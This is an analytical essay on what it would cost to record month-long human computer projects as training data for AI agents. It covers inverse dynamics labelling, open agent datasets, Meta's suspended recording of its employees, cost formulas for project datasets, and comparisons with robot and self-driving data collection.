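The company Standard Intelligence applied OpenAI's labelling method to computer use in general. The company reports in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* that it trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings, then used it to label a collection of 11 million hours of web footage. Such footage includes film editing, coding livestreams and people playing games. The company trained its agent, FDM-1, on part of the collection.

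Many inputs are easy to infer, since a K appearing on the screen usually means the user pressed K. But copying leaves no visible trace until the text is pasted, perhaps minutes later. The inverse dynamics model therefore processes the whole clip at once. It first fills in the inputs it predicts with the most confidence, then uses them to infer the harder ones.

At OpenAI's rate of $20 an hour, 40,000 hours would cost $800,000, and 11 million hours would cost $220 million. Storing the video costs far less. Sequoia Capital's *Standard Intelligence* puts the cost of the company's 30-petabyte storage cluster at under $500,000, or less than 5 cents per hour of video if the cluster holds all 11 million hours.

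In Standard Intelligence's tests, models trained on the inferred labels became better at moving the mouse and operating menus than models trained on the contractors' recordings. They learned typing more slowly, which the company attributes to errors in the labels. FDM-1 can also make a gear in a 3D design program and find a bug in a mock banking app. These results come from demonstrations and internal tests, so they don't show how FDM-1 compares with other agents on a standard benchmark.

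FDM-1 doesn't write out reasoning before it acts, and it wasn't built from a language model. OpenCUA's results suggest that this shouldn't work, but OpenCUA used only 27,000 short trajectories. Standard Intelligence is betting that with enough video, a model can learn the purpose of an action from what people do before and after it. That seems plausible for dragging a shape in a design program, but less so for choosing which shape the customer needs.

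### Newer datasets

The open datasets released in 2026 record more detail, but their tasks are still short. For *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts carry out about 10,000 tasks in 87 professional applications, including Blender and the accounting program GnuCash. The dataset includes continuous video, cursor movements and an average of 497 words of reasoning per step. The recordings total 55 hours, so the average task takes about 20 seconds.

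Nayak and colleagues call this more than 2.5 times as much as the largest earlier open dataset, ScaleCUA. They count ScaleCUA's 2 million screenshots as less than 20 hours of video, at 30 frames a second. That comparison is misleading, because a screenshot dataset saves roughly one image per action. By the same method, AgentNet's 421,000 screenshots would make about 4 hours of video, although its annotators spent more than 2,000 hours on the tasks. Continuous video does show things that screenshots miss, such as how a shape changes while someone drags it.

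The longest recordings come from *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein et al., 2026), which recorded 20 people's phone use for a month without giving them any tasks. This produced 1,800 hours of screen time, or about 90 hours per person, in which a model labelled more than 360,000 actions. When the labelling was also tested on a computer, descriptions based on both screenshots and inputs matched people's own descriptions better than those based on screenshots alone, which tended to miss quick keyboard commands. FDM-1's trouble with typing also suggests that keyboard input is hard to identify from the screen alone.

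The researchers trained a model to use a month of history by writing notes on what the user is doing and looking up relevant earlier notes. It predicted the user's next actions 39% better than the strongest prompted model, as scored by another AI model, but only 17% of its predictions closely matched what the user did. Phone users switch between messages, videos and shopping, so a month of these recordings doesn't contain a month-long project.

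Other groups are replacing recordings with generated data and practice. *DeskForge* (2026) runs real applications in a controlled desktop, where software can label everything on the screen. Its dataset has 1.2 million images and 160 million labelled screen elements. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers over 30,000 computer tasks that a program can check. It shows that both practice on such tasks and training on stored demonstrations improve open models.

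### Meta's recordings of its employees

An employer can record much longer work than a contractor's ten-minute task, and it is already paying for the time. In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots, to train AI agents. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports this from memos seen by Reuters. The software covered hundreds of websites, including GitHub and the messaging service Slack, and employees couldn't opt out, according to RTÉ. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes a memo in which Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, imagined a future where agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review it.

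Every thousand Meta employees could have produced up to about 167,000 hours of recordings a month, four times as many as Standard Intelligence's contractors recorded in total. In the cost formula, the extra pay per hour is zero, as it is for Tesla's customers. But those customers can decline to share their data, whereas Meta's employees could not, and they worried about exposing passwords, immigration documents and card details. Some also feared that they were training their replacements. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, and in June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

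Meta suspended the programme later that month, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the recorded data, including private conversations. Washenko reported the suspension on 22 June in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026). It was still in force two months later, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta says taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

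Even if the recording had continued, Meta might not have used it to study long projects. Meta said in its announcement that models needed to learn basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. An employer could still combine the same recordings into records of projects if it kept them in order and knew which project each hour belonged to.

### From six minutes to a month

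The table compares typical recorded tasks with a working month of 167 hours.

| Recordings | Typical length of a task | Tasks that would fit in a month |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's house building | About 10 minutes | 1,000 |
| AgentNet | About 6 minutes, including the annotator's checks | 1,700 |
| CUA-Suite | 20 seconds | 30,000 |

Standard Intelligence doesn't give a typical length for its videos. FDM-1 can take in about 1 hour 40 minutes of video at once, using a million tokens, so a month of work would need 100 million tokens. The model would have to summarise or look up earlier work, as Shaikh and colleagues' model does.

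AgentNet's annotators and the phone users both took about 200 actions an hour. At that rate, a working month contains more than 30,000 actions, about three times the earlier estimate based on one action a minute.

Each AgentNet task begins with a goal that the annotator has already chosen, such as inserting a table with five rows. Playing 1,700 of these tasks one after another wouldn't amount to a project, because short recordings leave out the decisions about which goals to pursue. Someone running a project has to decide that the slide needs a table, and perhaps a week later that the whole presentation is unnecessary.

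### What happens away from the screen

A longer recording would include more of those decisions, but often not the reasons for them. For example, a product manager might delete a planned feature because a customer said on the phone that nobody would use it. The recording would show only someone deleting a paragraph. A model asked to write the reasoning afterwards, as in OpenCUA, would have to invent a reason, and the agent might learn to delete features for that reason. This is less of a problem for a six-minute task, where most of the actions can be understood from the goal and the screen.

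A recording of one person's screen also misses their colleagues' work. Shaikh et al. give the example of a researcher who reads the reviews of a paper and then messages the co-authors to divide up the revisions. A recording of the researcher's screen would show the message and, some days later, a revised paper, but not the revisions being made on the co-authors' computers. Recording the whole team would capture that work, but everyone would have to agree, and Meta's experience suggests that many wouldn't.

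Some outcomes of a project appear only after weeks. An inverse dynamics model can label a key press because its effect is usually visible within seconds or minutes. But it may not be clear whether the key press was part of a good plan until after a product launch, in a sales report that the person never opens. Physical Intelligence's robots could learn from their mistakes because someone marked each attempt as a success or failure within minutes. Project recordings need a similar judgement, so the people collecting them would have to follow up long after the recording ended and connect the result to decisions made weeks before.

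How much of the work a screen recording misses depends on the job. A programmer at a fully remote company may do nearly everything in a code editor, GitHub and Slack, so a recorder could save most of the work, including many of the reasons behind it. A recording of a construction manager's screen would capture much less.

### What current agents learned from

The public doesn't know how much recordings of people contributed to the leading agents. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the companies behind those agents kept their training data and methods secret. At that time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% on the test where OpenCUA-72B scored 45.0%, but without the training details, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether better recordings explain the difference.

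Standard Intelligence says the usual method has two steps, in which a language model that can read images is trained on screenshots annotated by contractors and then practises in environments built for particular tasks. The company is promoting an alternative, so it has a reason to make this method sound limited. Not every open project uses both steps. OpenCUA trained its models only on stored examples, while CUA-Lite supports both steps.

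Some developers have more recordings than they release. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, collected AgentNet's Ubuntu tasks. The OpenCUA project analysed nearly 24,000 of these, but Moonshot agreed to publish only 5,000. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any model on the recordings of its employees before it suspended the programme.

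## What a dataset of month-long projects would cost

At $100 an hour, wages for recording 10,000 month-long projects would total $160 million. This is an original estimate, as are the other totals below, and it combines published pay rates with several guesses. It counts a month of one person's work as 160 hours, instead of the 167 used so far, to simplify the arithmetic. One project would cost $16,000 in wages, and 100,000 projects would cost $1.6 billion.

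### What skilled contractors earn

AI developers already buy skilled labour through companies such as Mercor, which pays lawyers, doctors and other professionals to help train and test models. The job board AITraining.jobs lists openings at Mercor and its competitors. Its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) reports that the median of 3,262 advertised rates in December 2026 was $50 an hour, and that typical pay ran from $35 to $150.

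Pay for the same profession varies widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists platform medians ranging from $30 to $110 an hour for software work, $20 to $141 for law and $18 to $180 for finance. A few specialists earn more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. Average pay at Mercor is above $85 an hour, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. So $100 an hour is a reasonable guess for an experienced professional.

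An $85 hourly rate may still be too low for a month of someone's time. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, or just over an hour and a half of work at $85 an hour. At that pace, a 160-hour project would take more than three months. To finish in one month, people would have to take leave from a job or quit, and they would probably want more money for that.

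AI developers also pay Mercor's share. Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what AI developers spend, so a developer pays about $1.50 for each dollar a contractor earns. This amount could rise, since Mercor expects its gross margin to grow from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% next year (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*).

### Low, middle and high cases

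For whole projects, the cost formula becomes

**Cost per usable project = 160 · s · w · m · f / y**

Here s is the number of people on the project, f is what the developer pays for each dollar of wages, and y now counts usable projects instead of usable hours. The formula no longer includes equipment because the recorder is software and storage is cheap.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
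| Pay per hour, w | $50 | $100 | $180 |
| People per project, s | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Hours worked per hour recorded, m | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Price per dollar of wages, f | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Usable share, y | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| **Cost per usable project** | **$9,800** | **$40,000** | **$518,000** |
| 10,000 projects | $98 million | $400 million | $5.2 billion |
| 100,000 projects | $980 million | $4 billion | $52 billion |

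The low case uses the median advertised rate and assumes the developer hires people directly. The high case uses the median rate for finance on the best-paying platform. The values of s, m and y are guesses.

The extra hours in m are the time people spend checking the recordings, removing private information and explaining their decisions. Some of this work could be cheap. Claude's written reasoning for the AgentNet recordings cost about $0.60 per six-minute task, or $960 for a 160-hour project at that rate. But people would have to supply any reasons that never appeared on the screen. Robot developers sometimes label only part of their data. Allshire and colleagues, for example, marked the separate steps in only 1,552 of their 3,553 hours.

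A recording failure is also more likely to affect a whole project than a single hour. If recording fails on 2% of days, 98% of the hours are intact, but only 67% (0.98^20) of projects have all 20 working days. A project with a missing day is still useful for teaching individual steps, but less useful for teaching how the work fits together, particularly if the plan changed that day.

AI developers could easily pay for 10,000 projects in the middle case. The basic $160 million in wages equals about 40 days of Mercor's current payments to contractors. Mercor's revenue was reportedly $614 million in the first half of 2026, with about 91% of it coming from companies that build AI models. Those companies therefore spent about $93 million a month at Mercor alone, and the middle case would equal a little over four months of that spending.

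By the same comparison, 100,000 projects look like a serious commitment. They would cost $4 billion, twice Mercor's annualised revenue in June, though *AI 2027* imagines spending on that scale. A large company could afford that if it expected the data to work, since it is about one and a half times what Tesla spent on research and development in a single quarter. The $52 billion in the high case is nearly twice what Waymo has raised since 2020, and it is hard to imagine anyone paying that much for an untested kind of data.

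### Converting robot hours into projects

Robot datasets are small when measured in month-long projects. If a project takes 160 hours, DROID's 350 hours equal about two projects, the 10,000 hours behind π0 equal about 62, and the 500,000 hours behind GEN-1 equal about 3,100. The table shows how these counts change with project length. It includes Dyna's million hours of video, which *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) cites as evidence that robotics data has become less scarce.

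| Dataset | One day (8 hours) | One week (40 hours) | One month (160 hours) | Three months (480 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 44 | 9 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| ABC-130K | 444 | 89 | 22 | 7 |
| π0 | 1,250 | 250 | 62 | 21 |
| GEN-1 | 62,500 | 12,500 | 3,100 | 1,000 |
| DYNA-2 | 125,000 | 25,000 | 6,250 | 2,100 |

Whether 3,100 projects is a lot depends on what a model learns from a long recording. In imitation learning, every step is a training example. At the AgentNet annotators' pace, one project contains about 32,000 actions, and 10,000 projects contain 320 million, about 760 times as many as AgentNet. A developer who mainly wants an agent to use software competently, or to keep track of what it did days earlier, gets plenty of examples from each project.

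Choices whose results appear weeks later are much rarer. If a project has five of them, 10,000 projects have 50,000, and these would be spread over many kinds of work. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive Foody (2026) counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. Divided evenly among 800, 10,000 projects would give each occupation 12 or 13 projects and about 60 such choices. By contrast, Generalist describes its half a million hours as people doing "millions of activities", and it is clear within seconds or minutes whether each one worked.

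Suppose a developer wants to find out from results alone whether one choice is better than another, for example whether to rewrite an old program or repair it. A standard rule for the number of projects needed in each group is

**n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²**

where p is the average success rate and d is the difference to detect. (The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.) If rewriting succeeds 60% of the time and repairing 50%, then n ≈ 16 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.1² ≈ 400. The developer would need about 800 projects in which somebody faced this one choice, or 8% of a 10,000-project dataset.

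Imitation avoids some of this problem. An engineer with 20 years' experience has already seen rewrites fail, and a model that copies the engineer's choices benefits from that experience without needing data on the results. The number of good choices in the data then matters more than the number of results. But experts often disagree about such choices, and the model can't learn which ones to copy unless the records include how the projects turned out.

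Processing the recordings differently wouldn't add new decisions. Lorica mentions a project that turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of data in a robot's format. A program could similarly make ten copies of a project record with different names and figures, but they would all contain the same decisions.

### Calendar time

Paying more people to record at once shortens the collection. If 75% of projects are usable, about 13,300 people recording for a month would produce 10,000 usable projects. That is less than half the number of people Mercor pays on a given day, and 0.3% of the five million experts Foody says are in Mercor's network. With a month for recruitment and two weeks for checking, the developer would have the dataset in about ten weeks.

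The developer would need about 133,000 recorders to get 100,000 usable projects. If only 30,000 were available at a time, recording would take five months instead of one. Even so, a forecast based on how slowly people record projects today would probably be as wrong as the robot forecasts based on teleoperation rates.

Successive rounds of correction take longer, and extra people don't help much. With methods like DAgger, experts can't start the next round until the developer has trained the latest model and watched it work. The time for k rounds is at least

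**k · (L + c)**

where L is how long each recording takes and c is the time spent on checking, training and running the new model. If every round needs a month of human work, k rounds take at least k months even when c is zero. With L at four weeks and c at two, seven rounds, as many as Tesla used in its 2021 camera project, would take 42 weeks. When Allshire and colleagues corrected their box-folding robot, by comparison, each round needed no more than an hour and a half of new recordings.

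A developer could shorten the later rounds by starting them partway through a project:

1. During the first round, software saves a complete copy of the project at the end of every day, including its files, messages and applications.
2. After training, the agent starts from one of these copies and continues the work.
3. An expert finds where the agent went wrong, returns to the last good point, and works from there until the effect of the correction is clear.
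4. Other experts do the same from other points at the same time.

Four experts could then cover all four weeks of a project in one week. If only the first of the seven rounds is full-length, and each of the others takes one week of expert work plus two of checking and training, the total falls from 42 weeks to 6 + 6 × (1 + 2) = 24. Most of that is checking and training. Starting several attempts from the same copy also makes it easier to judge choices, because the attempts share everything that happened before the choice and fewer are needed to see which option is better.

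An expert has to understand a half-finished project before correcting it. If that takes one day of a five-day session, each hour of correction costs 25% more. If the correction takes only one day, the extra day spent understanding the project doubles its cost. Short corrections are worthwhile only when the expert can understand the project quickly, perhaps because they worked on the original.

The method also requires a project that a computer can restore to an earlier state. Software is relatively easy to restore. Foody says that Deeptune, a company Mercor acquired, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. But a developer can't return a customer to how they were before the agent sent the wrong quote. A simulated customer might work, as simulated road users did for Waymo, but it would have to react like a real one.

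Decisions whose effects appear late also limit the saving. If a bad decision in week one causes trouble in week four, an attempt that stops after a week won't reveal it. The agent could continue the project by itself, possibly much faster than a person, but it would still have to wait for anything outside the computer, such as a two-week survey.

### Recording work that someone already pays for

Most month-long projects go ahead whether or not anyone records them. If an employer records such a project, the cost of the data is only the extra expense that recording adds. The same is true of the data Tesla collects from its customers, who would be driving anyway.

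Suppose the employer offers people $10 an hour to agree to the recording, or $1,600 per project. Somebody spends ten hours at $100 an hour removing confidential material and noting how the project turned out, which costs $1,000. Written reasoning at AgentNet's rate adds $960. If half the records are usable, because employers cancel some projects and some customers object, the cost is

**(1,600 + 1,000 + 960) / 0.5 = $7,120 per usable project**

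At that price, 10,000 projects cost about $71 million and 100,000 cost about $710 million, less than a fifth of the middle case. The records would also show real customers and consequences, which a project invented for contractors may lack. But an employer can record only the work it is already doing, so a bank, for example, would record thousands of similar monthly reports.

The $10 an hour is the least certain of these figures. In the same month that Meta announced it would record its employees, it told them it would cut about 10% of its workforce, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). People who think they are training their replacements may want far more. At $50 an hour, a usable project would cost about $19,900, which is only half of the middle case. Security could be another obstacle, because a month of someone's work contains far more confidential material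 than a set of graded answers. 茄子 notes that Meta stopped working with Mercor after a cyberattack in March and had not resumed by July.

Old company archives cost even less. In November 2026, a bankruptcy judge allowed Google to buy employee data from the defunct Spirit Airlines for $10 million (Smalley 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). The data include about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, so Google paid less than 2 cents per message. Under an agreement with the flight attendants' union, Google will have identifying details removed, and an independent assessor will check the result. The agreement also excludes safety and disciplinary records, which protects employees but probably removes some evidence of which decisions went wrong.

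Failed start-ups sell their archives too. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that SimpleClosure, which helps companies shut down, processed nearly 100 such deals in a year and recovered over $1 million for the founders, or roughly $10,000 a deal. 财闻's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reports that Mercor has offered up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for start-ups' code, Slack messages, emails and Zoom meeting records. If a start-up employed ten people for two years, a price of $10,000 works out to $42 per person-month and a price of $300,000 to $1,250, compared with $16,000 per person-month in wages for a new recording.

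An archive is an incomplete record of a company's projects, though. It contains messages, documents and versions of the code, but few of the clicks, searches and abandoned drafts between them. Its great advantage is that it covers years, so a developer can look up how a decision turned out. Futurism questions whether the habits of failed companies are the right ones to teach. Those companies' archives could still serve as labelled examples of failure, which Physical Intelligence found useful for robots, but someone would have to work out which decisions caused a company to fail.

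New laws could cut off much of this supply. A bill in Washington state would restrict employers from selling or transferring workers' data for AI training, even with names removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). The bill is also meant to stop employers from training their own models on workers' emails and messages. If other states passed similar laws, developers would have to rely more on contractors who agree to each recording, at closer to $40,000 a project.

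### The number of projects needed

Between the low and high cases, pay changes the cost by a factor of 3.6 and team size by a factor of 4. The usable share changes it by a factor of 1.8, the agency's share by 1.5, and recording overhead by about 1.4. The number of projects could change it by a factor of 100 or more, because nobody has measured how many month-long records a model needs.

If 1,000 records were enough to teach month-long projects to a model that already handles week-long tasks, they would cost $40 million in the middle case. If the model needed records of 100 projects in each of 800 occupations, they would cost $3.2 billion. Both numbers are plausible, because it is unknown how much of what an agent learns in one occupation helps it in another. Learning to manage an advertising campaign might help it manage a building project, in which case it wouldn't need separate records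 for every occupation.

A developer could test this by training models on 100, 300 and 1,000 project records, then having each attempt month-long projects it hasn't seen. The recordings would cost the same $40 million, since the smaller sets can be drawn from the largest. Judging the finished projects would cost extra, and three results would be too few to predict the effect of 100,000 records with any confidence. But if going from 300 to 1,000 records improved the model no more than adding the same number of hours of shorter tasks, the developer would have little reason to spend billions on recording month-long projects.

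## How far the robot and driving cases predict the agent case

The table compares the main efforts to collect behaviour data for robots, cars and computer agents. A dash means that no figure is public.

| Case | Who paid | Amount | Time taken | Typical task | What the data achieved | What supplemented or replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | Google | 130,000 demonstrations | 17 months | Seconds | 97% success on familiar tasks | A web-trained model, then pooled data |
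| Open X-Embodiment | 34 laboratories, before pooling | Over a million trajectories | – | Mostly seconds | Large gains for labs with little data | Web training |
| DROID | 13 institutions | 350 hours | 1 year | 17 seconds | 22-point gain on six tasks | New demonstrations of each task |
| Physical Intelligence | The company | Tens of thousands of hours | Under 2 years | Seconds to 15 minutes | Housework in unfamiliar homes | Robots' own attempts, human video |
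| Generalist | The company | Over 500,000 hours | – | Seconds | 99% success on three tasks | About an hour of robot data per task |
| Ambi Robotics | Its customers | 22 robot-years | 4 years | About 7 seconds | A move from sorting parcels to stacking them | Conventional engineering |
| Tesla | Car buyers | 17 billion miles on FSD | About 6 years | A car journey | Driverless rides in a few cities | Clips of rare events |
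| Waymo | Investors, then passengers | 5.6 million miles by safety drivers in one dataset | 11 years to public driverless rides | A taxi ride | Driverless service in 14 cities | Simulation, driverless trips |
| Minecraft model | OpenAI | 1,962 hours | – | 10 to 20 minutes | Made 70,000 hours of web video usable | Web video, practice |
| AgentNet | The OpenCUA project | 22,625 tasks | 6 months | 6 minutes | 45% on a desktop test | AI-written reasoning |
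| Meta's employees | Meta, through normal salaries | – | 2 months | Whole working days | Nothing announced | – |

Of these, only Meta's recordings could have covered work lasting weeks, and the company stopped making them after about two months. The other cases can show how developers behave when the data they want is scarce, but not what a model learns from a month-long record.

### The usual order and its exceptions

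Most robot developers began by paying for demonstrations. When that proved slow, they pooled their data or recorded people with cheaper equipment. They now want robots to collect data while doing paid work, and to improve further through practice and simulation. Physical Intelligence has moved furthest in this direction, from teleoperation to its robots' own attempts and its customers' recordings.

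Many companies are still at the recording stage. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* describes start-ups that film people, operate robots in factories and homes, or pay workers to wear exoskeletons that make them move like a robot. Scale AI, a data company, is trying all of these. The start-ups hope working robots will eventually supply more data, but for most of them that is only a plan.

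Several cases do not follow the order. Tesla and Ambi started with a product that customers wanted. Waymo relied heavily on simulation before it had many passengers. Apple's Gigaflow driver used no demonstrations, though it was only run in simulation.

Agent developers had text before they had recordings, and they sold chatbots and coding assistants long before either could run a month-long project. Tesla is therefore their closest precedent, and a programmer who corrects a coding assistant does much the same job as a driver who takes over from FSD.

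In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Patel asked Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, why language models weren't already learning every job from their users. Levine thought they were close to it, and said developers already did a manual version, since everyone who deploys a model looks at what it does and adjusts it. Hu notes that self-driving engineers also build simulations from the logs of deployed cars, because otherwise the simulations drift from the situations the cars actually meet.

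If agent developers continue this way, they will probably buy project records late, for the kinds of work where they find agents failing in the logs. Physical Intelligence's customers already choose what to record this way. These purchases could be much smaller than a collection covering every occupation.

### What agents have in their favour

Practice is easier to set up in software than with physical robots. Someone had to put the objects back after every attempt by Physical Intelligence's robots, whereas a computer can restore a folder of files automatically and run a hundred copies at once. Goldberg says that simulation works well for robots that fly or walk but is unreliable for handling objects, because a submillimetre error can decide whether a gripper carries a glass or drops it. An accounting program avoids this problem because the practice copy is identical to the original. However,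 the customers and colleagues who would send invoices still have to be simulated, and simulating them accurately is as hard as simulating friction.

Language models also learn a great deal about projects before they train on a recording of one, because the web is full of project plans, textbooks and accounts of what went wrong. Levine told Patel that no self-driving car in 2009 could have inferred what might happen on a floor with a "slippery" sign, but that current models can make a reasonable guess without slipping first. Levine also considers such prior knowledge essential for learning by practice, because a system that starts with none takes far too long to learn from its own attempts. OpenAI's Minecraft experiments support this, since the model that practised without first learning from video achieved almost nothing.

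Much depends on whether models can combine short skills into long work. Levine's example is a language model that can write a recipe in the phonetic alphabet, which people use almost exclusively to show how single words are pronounced. One of Physical Intelligence's robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts, threw the extra one back in the bin and carried on folding, which the team hadn't expected. If projects work like this, an agent that can plan, test, write and negotiate may not need an example of all four in the same month-long record.

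The robot had about one second of memory, yet it completed tasks lasting minutes. Levine compares this to a well-rehearsed skill that a person performs without thinking. So short a memory is enough for laundry partly because the robot can see from a half-folded shirt what to do next. An agent can tell much less from the current state of a half-finished project. For example, the files may not show that a supplier has already refused the obvious solution, so the agent has to remember the refusal or write it down.

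Levine wants robots to do jobs that last as long as most office projects. An owner would give a robot housekeeper one set of instructions, such as dinner at six and laundry on Saturdays, and it would follow them for six months or a year. Levine's median estimate for this is 2030. The plan is to start robots on small jobs and let them learn while they work, which doesn't require anyone to record a year of housekeeping.

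Deployed agents produce logs, as deployed cars do. Hu points out that cars were unusually easy to learn from because they already had electronic controls and built-in sensors. Coding has a similar advantage, since an agent's commands and their results are already text. Work that uses the whole desktop is harder to capture. The logs also mostly record what agents do, including their mistakes, so they aren't much use as examples until a person corrects them or there is some other sign of which attempts succeeded.

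### What agents have against them

Feedback on a project can take weeks. When a robot spoils a T-shirt, the mistake is visible and the robot can try again, but Levine notes that someone who gets a wrong answer from a language model may never find out it was wrong. Hu describes a shorter delay, in which an agent starts a long-running command and can't see any output until it finishes. Hu's remedy is to let the agent look at the output as it appears and stop the command early. That removes delays caused by the agent's tools, but not delays caused by other people, such as a customer deciding whether to renew a contract.

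Projects also vary more than towels or roads. Karpathy, the former head of Tesla's AI work, told Patel in October 2025 that driving is just one of thousands of things people do, and that general software engineering has more "surface area". Recordings from 32 places were enough to teach a robot to fold towels almost anywhere. Two product launches may have little in common, and nobody knows how many an AI would have to learn from before it could handle almost any new one.

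An agent also has to take over a situation that already exists. A driving game can create a car at the start of a session and delete it at the end, but a real car exists before the drive and has to be parked afterward. Hu compares this to an agent that joins a workplace and inherits its files, running programs and Slack conversations. A practice project that begins with an empty folder leaves out much of this difficulty.

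Many projects have no clear measure of success. Anyone can see whether a robot has made an espresso, but two experienced managers may disagree about whether a reorganisation succeeded. A model trained on either manager's ratings may learn to please that manager.

Finally, the records are private, which makes pooling less likely. Open X-Embodiment published laboratories' recordings of robots moving blocks, but a bank has good reason not to show its competitors how it prices a loan. Large employers might instead train agents on their own records, in which case even extensive recording would do little to improve general-purpose models.

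### What took self-driving so long

The forecast of a long delay for agents rests largely on driving, so the cause of the delay there matters. Karpathy told Patel that a truck drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986, and recalled a faultless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public six years later.

Karpathy explains the gap as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine. Each further nine, starting with 99%, takes about the same amount of work. By Karpathy's rough count, Tesla gained two or three nines in five years.

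This pattern is hard to explain by data alone. If error follows a power law in the amount of data with exponent −α, the data must grow by the same factor for every nine:

**Data multiplier per nine = 10^(1/α)**

Each nine takes 100 times as much data as the one before if α = 0.5, and ten billion times as much with Mobileye's α = 0.1. So each nine can take the same amount of work only if engineers also improve the models and select better data, or if the data grows exponentially at little cost.

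Comparing Tesla with Waymo gives stronger evidence that ordinary driving data wasn't the main constraint. Tesla had far more of it, but Waymo removed the driver years earlier. Waymo did so with lidar, detailed maps, remote staff and a small service area, all of which make mistakes less likely or less serious. Waymo's recordings probably cost about 1% of the money it raised, and one of its models performed as well when trained on a random tenth of them as when trained on all of them.

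Other parts of the delay came from limited technology and from misjudging the problem. Levine says that in 2009 developers could engineer a good demonstration but got stuck when they tried to make the car's perception work everywhere. Hu recalls that from 2017 to 2020 the industry concentrated on recognising objects and assumed that driving around them would be relatively simple.

Data on rare events was scarce throughout, however, and this mattered because the cars had to be very reliable. A car that only needs to be right 90% of the time can ignore events as rare as a fallen motorcyclist, but it has to handle them to match a careful human driver. Driverless taxis could have arrived years earlier, with the data Waymo already had, if the public had tolerated crashes as readily as it tolerates a chatbot's mistakes.

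The main disagreement in the interview was over whether agents face the same demand for reliability. Patel raised the usual objection that people make a driving mistake about once every seven years, and that a coding agent doesn't have to be that good. Karpathy replied that production software does have to be that good, because one error can leak the personal details of millions of people. Patel added that an agent writing code constantly would do seven years' worth of work much sooner than a person would.

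Karpathy is right about software that runs a bank, but many month-long projects end in a report, a design or a program that someone can check before using it. A failed attempt at one of these wastes only computing time and the reviewer's time. Agents should become useful for such projects long before anyone lets them negotiate with customers unsupervised for a month.

Patel also argued that self-driving developers spent much of their decade giving cars perception and common sense, which agents now get from language models. Moving an agent into a new occupation might then be like moving a working self-driving car to a new city, which is difficult but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted that models generalise so well. Waymo's expansion gives Patel some support, since the company took eleven years to open in one area and six more to reach 14 cities.

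They agreed that software should spread faster than cars, because another copy of a model costs much less than another car. Karpathy called bits "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", but he expected agents to face their own versions of insurance disputes, hidden remote operators and people who put traffic cones on Waymo cars.

On a closing slide from late 2025, Hu put agents' success rate at 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of complete paid projects, and said that self-driving was at this stage in 2015. If agents progressed at the same speed as self-driving, they would reach the equivalent of Waymo's public launch in 2030 and of its 14 cities in 2036. Hu gives no reason to expect the same speed, though, and Hu's company, Abundant, sells datasets for training coding agents, so it benefits if developers expect a lot of work to remain.

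*Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* argues that anyone who doubts a company could start on self-driving today and solve it in three years should also doubt that general-purpose robots will arrive that soon. The same reasoning applies to agents in jobs where mistakes are dangerous and nobody reviews the work.

### Substitutes for real data

Levine's essay *Sporks of AGI* argues that robot developers rely too much on substitutes for real robot data, such as simulation, human video and hand-held grippers. (A spork tries to be both a spoon and a fork.) The argument goes roughly like this:

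1. A model can carry over from the substitute only behaviour that also works on the real robot, in situations where it doesn't distinguish between the two.
2. A more capable model gets better at telling them apart, so less carries over.
3. Developers can hide the differences from the model, for instance by editing human hands out of a video, but this also hides information that the model could have used.
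4. Substitutes should therefore supplement real data and not replace it.

Levine reported that many readers had called the essay obvious, but they were evenly split on whether it was obviously right or wrong. One reader replied that a tennis player can develop most of their skill in drills before facing strong opponents, so the useful question is how much real data a robot needs. Another expected simulators to improve faster than models' ability to spot them. A third thought that human hands resemble a robot hand more closely than a simple gripper does, which would make recordings of people the better data to collect if robots are going to have hands.

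Generalist's results favour the tennis player. They fit Levine's conclusion that some real data is necessary, but an hour of it per task was enough once the model had learned from recordings of people. Levine's view has changed little, and he still treated real-world data as central to robotics in an interview with Heater (2026), *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*.

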